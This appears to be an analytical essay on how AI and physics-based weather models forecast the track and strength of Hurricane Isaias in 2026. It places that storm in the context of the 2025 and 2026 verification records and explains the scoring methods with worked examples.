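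If a model timed the turn exactly right but moved the storm east 20% too slowly until Friday morning, the storm would be 1.6 degrees too far west and would make landfall at about 88.1 W, near the mouth of Mobile Bay. If it moved the storm east 40% too slowly, landfall would be at about 89.7 W, in southeastern Louisiana. So an error of a few kilometres per hour in a weak current, lasting two and a half days, could account for all of the forecasts' disagreement about where the storm would come ashore.

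The position of the ridge helps explain why the eastern forecasts were also faster. A storm already in the eastern Gulf would enter the strengthening southerly winds there sooner, while one still in the central Gulf would stay longer in weaker winds. This explanation of the models' arrival times is an inference, but the real storm also sped up as it moved into the eastern Gulf.

Slower movement, even without a stall, could produce the delay in the physics-based forecasts. From 4 a.m. on Thursday until landfall, Isaias moved north at an average of just under 20 km/h. At 12 km/h, it would have arrived a day later.

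A slower storm might also have come ashore farther west, because it could still have been over the Gulf when the trough began pulling it west. Papin expected the trough to capture Isaias after landfall and pull it slightly west as part of a new low over the Tennessee Valley. The official track moved from 87.6 W to 88.5 W during the twelve hours after it reached 31.0 N. No forecaster gave this explanation for the physics-based tracks, and it depends on the westward pull reaching far enough south, which the official positions don't show.

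### How strength and speed affected each other

The Center estimated about 20 knots of westerly wind shear on Thursday morning. It expected the shear to reach 40 to 50 knots in the last 12 to 24 hours before landfall, which would probably weaken the storm. The shear was already much weaker in the southern Gulf than in the north. Truchelut concluded on Monday that the longer the disturbance stayed in the south, the stronger it could become.

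The storm's path therefore affected its strength. On Wednesday evening, Lanza expected slightly less shear over Isaias because it was moving east-northeast, away from the strongest shear over the western Gulf. On Tuesday, he had warned that dry autumn air moving south across Texas and Louisiana could weaken the western half of the storm. If Isaias had lagged in the west, as in some forecasts, it would have spent more time near the strong shear and dry air.

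The storm's speed also affected how long it had to weaken before landfall. On Friday morning, Lanza expected the shear to take over when Isaias was 100 to 150 miles from land. The storm would cross that distance in five to eight hours at its landfall speed of 31 km/h, compared with 13 to 20 hours at 12 km/h. Lanza had pointed out on Wednesday that the storm's fast approach might limit its weakening.

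A storm's strength can in turn affect its track, and the measured shear can be used to estimate how much. If the westerly wind increased by 20 knots between about 1.5 km and 12 km, evenly through the mass of air in between, the average wind over that whole layer would be 10 knots stronger than the wind at the bottom. The average up to only 3 km would be about 2 knots stronger. A storm carried by the deep layer would therefore move about 350 km farther east in a day than one carried by the shallow layer.

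The storms in the models probably differed in depth by much less than that. But even a third of the effect would be more than 100 km a day, so modest differences in depth could have produced the distances between the forecast tracks.

These links form a loop. A slightly stronger storm is taller, so the westerly winds higher up carry it east faster. There it escapes the worst shear and the dry air, strengthens further, and reaches the southerly winds earlier. A weaker storm stays in the west, where more shear keeps it weak. This would explain why the forecasts fell into two groups, one with a fast, strong storm in the east and the other with a slow, weak storm in the west. Forecasters described several of the links, but it is an inference that the loop caused the split.

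### Which difference came first

The forecasts may have begun to differ because of the coarse grids of GFS and the ECMWF model, which tend to make a compact storm too weak. The regional hurricane models offer some support for this. They have much finer grids, and by Wednesday evening their landfall range was well east of Louisiana, even though HAFS takes the weather at its outer edges from GFS. If GFS still had Isaias heading for Louisiana in the same run, the likely cause would be how each model represented the storm itself. But no GFS track from that evening is available, so its forecast may have moved east as well.

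The AI models seem at first to contradict this explanation. Their grids are also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and DeepMind's separate peak-wind output doesn't affect its track. If a weak storm on the grid always went too far west, the AI tracks should also have been too far west, but Lowry describes the AI models as leaning east as a group.

An AI model could plausibly avoid this problem. In a physics-based model, the simulated storm moves with the winds at the heights it reaches, so a storm that is too shallow takes the wrong path. An AI model learns from a long series of analyses in which storms also look too weak, but their positions come largely from observations. It can therefore learn that a certain kind of blurred storm moves the way a tall hurricane does, and could predict the track correctly without first getting the storm's structure right. Nobody quoted in these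 accounts tested that idea on Isaias.

The other main possible explanation is a difference in the forecast large-scale winds. The models may have differed in how fast the ridge built west or how quickly the trough sharpened, and either difference would change the track of a storm of any strength. The Center's discussion explains how the ridge and trough would affect Isaias, but not whether the two groups of models forecast them differently.

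Uncertainty about the starting position probably explains less of the split between DeepMind and ECMWF. On Monday, the low was very broad, and its thunderstorms were farther south than most models had forecast. A model that started the storm too far north would have put it into stronger shear. But DeepMind's model starts from ECMWF's analysis, so an error in that analysis would have affected both. GFS starts from its own analysis, so a poor starting position could have mattered more for its forecast.

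Researchers could separate these causes using existing forecasts. All members of the ECMWF ensemble use the same grid, but their storms differ in strength. If the members with stronger storms also went farther east while the ridge and trough stayed much the same, the storm's depth probably mattered. If members with equally strong storms still ended up in different states, the surrounding winds would be the better explanation.

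## How far off each forecast was

A week after Isaias came ashore, Lowry published an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, which had compared the ensembles' forecasts with the storm's observed path. DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts, followed by two other AI ensembles and then, far behind, the physics-based ensembles.

### Three groups of ensembles

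HurriLab compared all the current versions of DeepMind's model with four other ensembles, two from ECMWF (IFS ENS and an AI ensemble) and two from NOAA (GEFS and an AI ensemble). ECMWF's AI ensemble went into service in July 2025. NOAA's followed in December 2025, so 2026 was its first hurricane season.

DeepMind's versions had very low fair energy scores at every lead time, and Lowry described them as nearly tied. The other two AI ensembles scored worse than DeepMind's but much better than the two physics-based ensembles, IFS ENS and GEFS. The physics-based ensembles had notably high scores, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average.

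The physics-based models' larger errors probably came from how they simulated the weather's development, rather than from their starting estimates of the atmosphere. Each agency's AI ensemble starts from much the same estimate as its physics-based one. If a poor estimate had been the main reason for GEFS's errors, the US AI ensemble should have done badly too, but it did much better than GEFS and also beat IFS ENS.

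It is harder to explain why DeepMind's model beat the other AI ensembles. In DeepMind's own tests, training on past storms made no significant difference at such short lead times, so that training may not be the reason. The ranking also doesn't show whether the second group's members were farther from the storm on average or had a less suitable spread.

HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, has a stake in how well AI models do. Before starting the company in June 2026, Hogsett was the Hurricane Center's Science and Operations Officer, responsible for bringing new research into operational forecasting (National Hurricane Center, 2026). On HurriLab's website, Hogsett describes leading the integration of an AI forecast model at NOAA. Hogsett also helped write the *Nature* paper on DeepMind's model. But Brennan, whose forecasters compete with the model, also told Meszaros that it predicted Isaias's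 path best.

The figures are preliminary because the Center may still revise the storm's recorded positions. A revision of 20 or 30 km could change the ranking of DeepMind's nearly tied versions, but it would make little difference to a forecast that was a day late.

### What the fair energy score measures

The fair energy score is the fair CRPS from DeepMind's training, applied to positions on a map. For an ensemble of N members with the storm at positions x₁ to x_N, and an observed position y, it is

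fair energy score = (1/N) Σₙ ‖xₙ − y‖ − (1 / 2N(N−1)) Σₙ Σₘ ‖xₙ − xₘ‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two points, so the first term is the members' average track error and the second is half the average distance between two members. The result is in kilometres, and if all the members forecast the same position, it equals their track error.

Suppose three members lie on a line, at 0, 30 and 60 km from the observed position. Their average error is 30 km. The distances between them are 30, 30 and 60 km, which average 40 km, and half of that is 20 km. The score is 30 − 20 = 10 km.

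If all three members were 180 km farther away, at 180, 210 and 240 km, the distances between them would be the same, so the second term would still be 20 km. The average error would be 210 km and the score 190 km. If the members were instead at 120, 210 and 300 km, the average error would still be 210 km, but the score would fall to 150 km.

Lowry took DeepMind's low scores as a sign that its forecasts were both accurate and confident. The scores are better evidence of accuracy than of confidence, because a confident ensemble and a widely spread one can get the same score. A large ensemble centred exactly on the storm, with its members spread evenly around it and a standard deviation of 100 km in each direction, would score about 37 km. So would an ensemble whose members all agreed on a point 37 km from the storm.

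The word "fair" refers to the adjustment for ensemble size. The ordinary energy score divides the double sum by 2N² instead of 2N(N−1), so it subtracts too little for the spread of small ensembles. In the first example, it would give 16.7 km instead of 10. The effect is much smaller for real ensembles. If half the average distance between members were 100 km, the ordinary score would be about 3 km too high for the 31 members of GEFS, 2 km too high for an ensemble of 50 and 0.1 km too high for DeepMind's 1,000 members. Ensemble size therefore can't explain much of the gap between DeepMind's model and the physics-based ones, even without the adjustment.

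### Twice the usual track error

Lowry doesn't say whose five-year average the physics-based ensembles' errors exceeded. Meteorologists often use the average error of the Center's official forecasts as a benchmark. If HurriLab did too, the scale can be roughly estimated from the typical official error, which is 30 to 40 miles per day of lead time. Twice the typical error would be 120 to 160 miles at two days and 180 to 240 miles (about 155 to 210 nautical miles) at three days.

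The ensembles' forecasts are usually less accurate than the official ones, so if HurriLab used the ensembles' own past errors instead, the threshold would be higher and the result would look worse for them.

The averages for Isaias come from very few forecasts. The table shows how many forecasts could be scored at each lead time under the Center's usual rules, assuming Isaias was a tropical cyclone from 18 UTC on 6 October to 06 UTC on 10 October.

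| Lead time | Runs at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC | Runs at 00 and 12 UTC only |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 13 | 6 |
| 24 hours | 11 | 5 |
| 36 hours | 9 | 4 |
| 48 hours | 7 | 3 |
| 60 hours | 5 | 2 |
| 72 hours | 3 | 1 |

Isaias stopped being a tropical cyclone within four days of the depression forming, so four-day forecasts made after it formed can't be scored. The three-day result might depend on a single start time shared by every ensemble, unless HurriLab also scored runs from before the depression formed.

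### Landfall: a day late and too far west

HurriLab also plotted each ensemble's errors in the time and place of landfall. About three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location. IFS ENS and GEFS put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

A track forecast can be very far off just because it is late. A storm moving at 15 mph covers 360 miles in a day, so a forecast with exactly the right path but a 24-hour delay would be 360 miles off, at least three times the typical official error at three days. Isaias moved at about this speed as it approached land. Interpolating between its reported positions puts it near 25.5 N, 89.0 W a day before landfall, about 370 miles from where it came ashore.

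The storms in the physics-based forecasts moved more slowly than the real one, so a day's delay would have put them less far behind than it would have at Isaias's actual speed. In a hypothetical forecast, a storm moving due north at 12 km/h reaches Biloxi, Mississippi, 24 hours after the real landfall. When Isaias reached Destin, this storm would still have been 288 km south of Biloxi. Its track error would have been about 370 km (230 miles), because it would have been about 325 km behind Isaias along the direction of travel and 175 km too far left. Most of the error would have come from speed, even though the forecast also put landfall in the wrong state.

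That hypothetical error is about twice the typical official error at three days, or a little more. A forecast of landfall in Mississippi a day late is therefore roughly what one would expect from an ensemble with errors "more than double" the average. Lowry gives no landfall point for either ensemble, so this example is not a reconstruction of their forecasts.

Lowry stressed that an error in timing can endanger people who are preparing or evacuating. The Center usually issues warnings 36 hours before the wind arrives, so a forecast that predicted its arrival 24 hours too late would have given people only about 12 hours' warning.

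If DeepMind's error of "a few hours" was three hours, its along-track error was about 93 km at Isaias's landfall speed of 31 km/h. That isn't negligible, but it is far smaller than the error from a day's delay, and it would hardly have changed when people needed to leave.

Lowry's text doesn't give HurriLab's distances from Destin, but the midpoints of Wednesday evening's landfall ranges are a rough substitute. The midpoint was about 35 km west of Destin for DeepMind's model and about 115 km west for the regional hurricane models, compared with about 230 km for a landfall at Biloxi. The regional models, which HurriLab's ranking doesn't include, therefore probably predicted the landfall location more accurately than IFS ENS and GEFS.

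### The official forecast, and the missing errors

HurriLab compared only ensembles, so its ranking doesn't include the official forecast, HCCA, or the single runs of GFS and the ECMWF model. Brennan said that DeepMind's model beat the other models on track, but that comparison doesn't cover the Center's own forecast for this storm.

The table compares one official National Hurricane Center forecast with the Center's later reports of where Isaias was. The Center issued the forecast at 4 a.m. Central time on Thursday, starting from the storm's state at 06 UTC. The forecast positions in the table are straight-line interpolations between the positions the Center gave.

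| | Friday, 7:20 a.m. | Landfall, Friday, 8:30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 30 hours | 43.5 hours |
| Forecast centre | 27.2 N, 88.1 W | 30.0 N, 87.6 W |
| Observed centre | 27.0 N, 87.6 W | 30.4 N, 86.5 W |
| Track error | 53 km (29 nautical miles) | 114 km (61 nautical miles) |
| Along-track part | 5 km too fast | 59 km too slow |
| Cross-track part | 53 km too far left | 97 km too far left |

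The first error is 33 miles, a little better than the 38 to 51 miles typical at that lead time. The second is 71 miles, near the top of the typical range of 54 to 73 miles. So this was an ordinary forecast. It placed landfall about an hour too late and a little over 100 km too far west.

The official forecast missed on the same side as the physics-based models, but by much less. It predicted that Isaias would move due north along 87.6 W on Friday afternoon and evening, but the storm drifted another 1.1 degrees east. Without GDMI's positions from the same hour, it isn't possible to tell whether following DeepMind's model completely would have reduced the error.

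Neither Lowry nor Meszaros gives Isaias track errors in nautical miles for any lead time. The James Franklin charts that Lowry has published average all the season's storms together, and Brian McNoldy's comments to Meszaros include no figures for Isaias. A proper comparison would need the errors at 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 and 72 hours for the official forecast, GDMI, HCCA, GFS and the ECMWF model, all from the same start times. The Center normally publishes such a table in its report on each storm, after reviewing the data.

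Unlike the ranking, such a table would show whether the Center lost accuracy by keeping its track west of GDMI's on Wednesday. Together with the forecast positions, it would also show how much of the physics-based models' error came from speed and how much from direction.

### Strength

Brennan told Meszaros, however, that DeepMind's model did worse than the Center's blended forecast at predicting the storm's strength. He gave no wind errors or lead times. In 2025, by contrast, DeepMind's intensity forecasts were better than the official ones at most lead times, according to Local 10.

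The official forecasts of strength were good for landfall but too low for the peak. Klos reported that the Center's first forecast, three days ahead, was for a Category 2 landfall. Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane. Early on Thursday, the Center forecast a peak of 110 mph early on Friday and winds of 105 mph that afternoon, while the storm was still over water. Its winds at landfall were 105 mph.

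In between, Isaias became stronger than the Center had expected. Its winds rose from 80 mph at 4 a.m. on Thursday to 120 mph by 7:20 a.m. on Friday, a little over 27 hours later. Interpolating Thursday's forecast to that time gives about 106 mph, 14 mph too low. FOX 35 Orlando's *Hurricane Isaias strengthens to category 3 storm on way to Florida* (2026) described the increase as rapid intensification, which forecasters define as a rise of at least 35 mph in 24 hours.

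The probabilities from DeepMind's ensemble weren't bad. The table gives Brier scores for the chances of a major hurricane that Lanza reported during the storm. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Chance of a major hurricane | Outcome | Brier score |
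|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, at peak, smaller ensemble | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |
| Tuesday, at peak, 1,000 members | 55% | Yes | 0.20 |
| Tuesday, at landfall, 1,000 members | 22% | No | 0.05 |
| Wednesday, at peak, 50 members | 50–60% | Yes | 0.16–0.25 |
| Wednesday, at peak, 1,000 members | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Wednesday, at landfall, 1,000 members | 25% | No | 0.06 |

All six grades describe the same storm, though, so they are little evidence of whether the probabilities are reliable in general.

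An ensemble's mean can be inaccurate even when its probabilities are sensible. On Wednesday, about a quarter of the 1,000 members had a major hurricane at landfall, a quarter had a Category 2 and half had something weaker. If those groups averaged 120, 103 and 75 mph, the mean would be about 93 mph, 12 mph below the observed wind. The mean can also be too low at the peak, because it averages members that peak at different hours. This might be why DeepMind's model did worse on strength, but that is only a guess without its hourly wind forecasts.

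A forecaster can adjust for that flattening. On Thursday, Papin chose a peak from the high end of the guidance. The observed peak was even higher, so the official forecast was closer to it than the middle of the guidance would have been.

The strength result is not evidence that the physics-based models beat DeepMind's, because the official forecast drew partly on DeepMind's model and the physics-based models erred in both directions. HAFS-B's peak on Friday was at least 20 mph too high, while GFS and the ECMWF model had forecast too weak a storm.

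## What the records of 2025 and 2026 add to one storm

DeepMind's model clearly beat the physics-based models at forecasting Isaias's track, but its forecasts of the storm's strength were worse than the Hurricane Center's. Two seasons of scores help show whether either result was typical.

### Why one storm is weak evidence

Isaias lasted long enough for about seven two-day forecasts to be scored, but they are not independent tests. Each run of a physics-based model starts partly from the previous run's short forecast, and every run uses the same grid and convection scheme. A model that moved Isaias east too slowly on Tuesday night was therefore likely to do so again on Wednesday morning.

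The formula for averaging several models also works for several runs of one model. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven runs are worth 1.75 independent forecasts and twenty are worth 1.9. No number of runs could be worth more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and neighbouring runs probably have more in common than distant ones, but extra runs of the same storm clearly add little. Better evidence has to come from other storms.

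Some storms are also much harder to forecast than others. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center's track errors in 2025 were low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa but much larger for Imelda and Fernand. Errors tend to be smaller for storms that are already strong. They also tend to be smaller when US coastal alerts are in force, which the Center attributes to the extra observations from aircraft. Isaias started weak but had alerts in force for most of its life, so it's hard to say whether its track should have been easier or harder to forecast than average.

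People tend to notice the storms in which one model does much better than another. Suppose two models are equally good, and the first has a 5% chance of winning by a wide margin in any one storm. Over ten storms, the chance of at least one such win is about 40%. People who hear only about that storm will think the first model is much better.

This is less of a worry for Isaias than for most storms. It was the only hurricane among the Atlantic's ten named storms of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and it hit Florida, so meteorologists would have compared the models whichever had been more accurate.

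A snowstorm in February 2026, taken alone, would suggest that physics-based models forecast better than AI models. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reported that GFS had consistently predicted a major hit on New York, while the AI models' forecasts were less certain. Many forecasters hesitated to predict more than a foot of snow, partly because GFS was alone in its forecast and partly because they doubted its record.

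### The 2025 Atlantic season

The most quoted figures for 2025 are preliminary. *Google’s new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season* gave average five-day track errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for GFS. In early November, Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model had performed best of 11 models and the US model had performed worst.

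The Hurricane Center's verification report of 30 March 2026 lists nearly the same five-day errors, 173 and 362 nautical miles. But Cangialosi and colleagues write in it that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast, and only from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

The table gives the report's average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles. All the columns cover the same forecasts. It excludes the season's first two storms because GDMI, DeepMind's ensemble mean, was not yet available, so the figures come from at most 11 of the 13 named storms.

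| Lead time | GDMI | Official | HCCA | ECMWF model | GEFS mean | GFS | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 193 |
| 24 hours | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 48 hours | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 72 hours | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 100.4 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 96 hours | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 146.4 | 221.3 | 78 |
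| 120 hours | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 192.3 | 362.3 | 59 |

The accounts give such different impressions mainly because they compare DeepMind's model with different forecasts. The well-known five-day figures mostly reflect how badly GFS did. Its five-day error was by far the largest in the table, and all the others were between 162 and 192 nautical miles. HCCA and the official forecast were slightly more accurate than DeepMind's model at five days, and the ECMWF model matched it.

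DeepMind's forecast was also an ensemble mean, while the GFS forecast was a single run. The mean of GFS's own ensemble, GEFS, had a five-day error of 192 nautical miles, little more than half that of the single run. DeepMind's five-day error was only 10% smaller than that of the GEFS mean.

On the other hand, "slightly" understates DeepMind's lead at shorter range. From 24 to 72 hours, its errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official ones. The gap looks smaller in the report's discussion because the report compares skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on CLIPER5, a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms behaved. CLIPER5's three-day error was 293.5 nautical miles, which gives the official forecast a skill of 72% and DeepMind's model 77%, so an 18% smaller error appears as a difference of five points.

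The lead at three days was 15 nautical miles (28 km), which is useful but on its own would rarely change which towns evacuate. The lead over the physics-based models was larger, at 34 nautical miles over the GEFS mean and 36 over the ECMWF model.

Even those gaps are much smaller than the one for Isaias. Someone who looked only at Isaias would correctly conclude that DeepMind's model is more accurate but would overestimate its usual advantage.

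The season's 103 three-day forecasts were also not independent. If they came evenly from 11 storms, and forecasts of the same storm had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 20 independent ones. So some of the 18% lead over the official forecast could be luck.

### A second ocean

In the eastern Pacific that same year, DeepMind's model and the official forecast were about equally accurate at 12 and 24 hours, and DeepMind's model was more accurate after that. Its average error was 45 nautical miles at three days, compared with 53 for the official forecast, and 87 at five days, compared with 112. This comparison leaves out the season's first five storms, again because GDMI was not available, and has only 49 five-day forecasts.

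DeepMind's lead over the official forecast was at short range in the Atlantic and at long range in the Pacific. I would not read much into either pattern, since a few long-lived storms dominate the four- and five-day averages in both oceans. DeepMind's lead over the physics-based models was more consistent. Its mean had a smaller error than both GFS and the ECMWF model at all eight lead times in both oceans, although the five-day margin over the ECMWF model in the Atlantic was tiny.

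### Erin and Melissa

Two Atlantic hurricanes in 2025 did much to build the model's reputation. For Erin, in August, DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts up to three days ahead and beat the official forecast, according to *Google’s AI model just nailed the forecast for the strongest Atlantic storm*.

The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* also ranks HAFS-A, the physics-based regional model, among the best for Erin's track. A forecaster who had chosen a model based on Erin might well have chosen HAFS-A, although its three-day error over the whole season was 107 nautical miles, much larger than DeepMind's 66.5.

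Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, had more in common with Isaias. Reinhart explained in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the winds steering Melissa were weak, the models disagreed widely, and its track depended partly on how quickly it developed. GFS repeatedly forecast that the storm would turn out to sea, and its five-day error averaged 500 miles (about 435 nautical miles), according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

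Melissa doesn't account for all of GFS's bad season. Even if a third of the season's five-day forecasts were for Melissa, GFS's average error for the other storms would still have been about 325 nautical miles.

*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reported that the official five-day track error for Melissa averaged about 100 nautical miles, roughly half the typical figure. Reinhart rated DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and much better than those of every other individual model. The official forecasts of strength were more accurate than those of all the models up to four days ahead.

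This is close to what happened with Isaias. DeepMind's model predicted the track best, a leading physics-based model went badly wrong in weak steering winds, and the forecasters predicted strength best. Two storms are a small sample, but they make it less likely that Isaias was a fluke.

Melissa also shows why the official forecast is an awkward benchmark for DeepMind's model. Local 10 reported that the model gave the Center's forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. Forecasters who use a good model well make smaller errors, which reduces the model's lead over them.

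Lowry gives DeepMind's model much of the credit for the whole season, because official errors were below their five-year average even though GFS's five-day error was the highest in 20 years. This is plausible at short range but harder to support at five days, where HCCA had the smallest error in the table and almost certainly didn't include DeepMind's forecasts in 2025. Giving GFS less weight, or correcting its errors, was evidently enough to keep five-day errors low.

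### The 2026 season

DeepMind's model again had the most accurate track forecasts in James Franklin's running scores for 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to Local 10. Its lead was largest in the four- and five-day forecasts, where it had almost no lead in the 2025 Atlantic scores.

Much of the change is probably due to where the storms were. Franklin's figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. The Atlantic had no hurricane until 7 October, the latest start in the satellite era, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). The eastern Pacific alone had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes over the season. The September scores therefore mostly reflect Pacific storms, and the five-day lead resembles the 22% lead DeepMind's model had there in 2025.

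The figures are good evidence that the model's success in the Pacific wasn't just luck in a single year. They are weaker evidence about its forecasts for Gulf hurricanes, because they don't include any hurricanes there.

On strength, the order was different. DeepMind's model roughly kept pace with the official forecast and outperformed the HAFS models, but HCCA did best.

After Isaias, Franklin updated the track scores. Lowry reported on 16 October that DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official forecast in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, but gave no percentages in the text. The updated scores include Isaias, so they add little independent support to the Isaias result. But they cover nearly all of the Atlantic season. McNoldy (2026) noted in *A Bittersweet Summary of the Exceptionally Quiet 2026 Hurricane Season* that the season very likely ended on 22 October.

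The Center's own verification of the 2026 forecasts will probably come out next spring. Its Atlantic sample will be small, with one hurricane and nine weaker storms.

### The missing European models

Franklin's 2026 scores omit both the ECMWF model and ECMWF's AI model. The ECMWF model was the best single physics-based model for Atlantic tracks from 2023 to 2025, so beating GFS is an easier test than beating ECMWF.

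In the 2025 report, the ECMWF model had larger track errors than the official forecast at every lead time in both oceans. If the ECMWF model did about as well in 2026, including it would not have changed which model came first.

ECMWF's AI model is the more serious omission from Franklin's charts. According to Local 10, both it and DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025. DeepMind's did better than both of ECMWF's ensembles in HurriLab's comparison for Isaias, but that comparison covers only one storm. Scores for the two AI models on the same forecasts across the 2026 season would be a much better test of whether DeepMind's is the best AI model or only the best one in Franklin's charts.

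### An AI model that was good on track and bad on strength

ECMWF's AI model also shows that knowing a model uses AI isn't enough to judge its forecasts. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reported that the AI model predicted cyclone tracks substantially better than the physics-based model, but tended to make cyclones too weak. Lowry was harsher, calling its strength forecasts "absolutely atrocious" and no better than a simple forecast from past averages.

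The two results may have a common cause. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* explains that training tends to smooth the model's forecasts, which improves track accuracy but reduces extremes.

Suppose the wind at some point two days from now is equally likely to be 100 mph or 30 mph, depending on exactly where a hurricane goes. A network trained to minimise squared error, if it must give a single answer, does best by forecasting 65 mph. That forecast will be wrong by 35 mph either way, but it avoids the risk of a 70 mph error that comes with choosing one of the two speeds. Over a whole map, the same averaging produces a broad, weak storm in a sensible average position.

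One possible cause is the stage of training in which the network forecasts several steps in a row and is scored on all of them. Later steps are more uncertain, so averaging over possible outcomes improves the score more. DeepMind's model is also trained over several steps, but its score rewards spread and it has a separate output for peak wind.

In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that adjusts a storm's predicted strength after the network has made its forecast. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents the method. In tests on storms from 2025, it cut the error in predicted strength to a third, according to Local 10.

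It would be wise to wait for live results. In the Center's Atlantic scores for 2025, the simple baseline for strength was off by 31 knots at three days, while DeepMind's model and the official forecast were both off by 14.6. An error a third the size of the baseline's would be about 10 knots, far lower than any in the table. More likely, the uncorrected model did much worse than the baseline, or the tests used a different set of storms.

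The correction applies only to ECMWF's single AI forecast, not to its AI ensemble, the one professional forecasters mostly use. The ensemble in HurriLab's ranking for Isaias therefore didn't have the correction. That ranking covers only track, so poor forecasts of the storm's strength would not have lowered the ensemble's rank.

### The best model and the best basis for a forecast

Lowry calls DeepMind's model the best ever, while Brennan would still base the forecast on a blend of models. Both can be right, because a blend can be more accurate than the best model in it.

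For track, the record supports Lowry fairly well. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the official forecasts' skill in 2025 as near its all-time high, and DeepMind's model scored about four to five points higher at one to three days ahead. Skill accounts for how difficult a season's storms were to forecast, so these results support "ever" better than raw errors would.

Lowry also told Meszaros that AI models improve in a year as much as models used to in a decade, which seems slightly exaggerated for the Atlantic. The Center's one- to three-day errors fell by about 75% over roughly two decades, or 7% a year. At that rate, the DeepMind model's lead over the ECMWF model in three-day forecasts in 2025 equals about six years of progress, which is still remarkable for its first season.

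For strength, the evidence favours Brennan. In the final Atlantic scores for 2025, DeepMind's model beat the official forecast at only three of eight lead times, from 36 to 60 hours, and tied at 72. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight. Local 10 had earlier called DeepMind's model the top model of 2025 for strength in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

The Center's forecasters also predicted rapid intensification better than the models did in 2025. The preview of the verification report measured this with the critical success index, which is the number of correctly predicted episodes divided by the number of episodes that were predicted or occurred. Isaias intensified rapidly, so the official forecast's better result for the storm's strength is consistent with the 2025 record.

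The main disagreement is over how much the other models improve a track forecast once DeepMind's is available. If two models have unbiased errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₁ the smaller, including the weaker model in a weighted average reduces the error only if the correlation between their errors is below σ₁/σ₂. Based on the three-day Atlantic errors from 2025, that limit is roughly 0.65 for the ECMWF model and 0.52 for GFS.

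If the correlation between the two models' errors were 0.3, the best blend would give the ECMWF model a weight of 22% and reduce the typical error from 66.5 to about 62 nautical miles, a useful but small gain. A blend could help much more at five days, where the two models' Atlantic errors were almost equal.

Brennan's argument that every storm poses different problems amounts to a claim that these correlations are low. The published averages don't test that claim, because they give the size of each model's errors but not how often the models err together.

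In 2026, the Center's TVCN forecast is a simple average of six inputs, including DeepMind's mean. Local 10 reported in September that DeepMind's model was beating all other publicly available track guidance. If that guidance included TVCN, averaging DeepMind's mean equally with the other five inputs made the track forecast worse than using DeepMind's model alone. A blend that gave DeepMind's model most of the weight might still do better.
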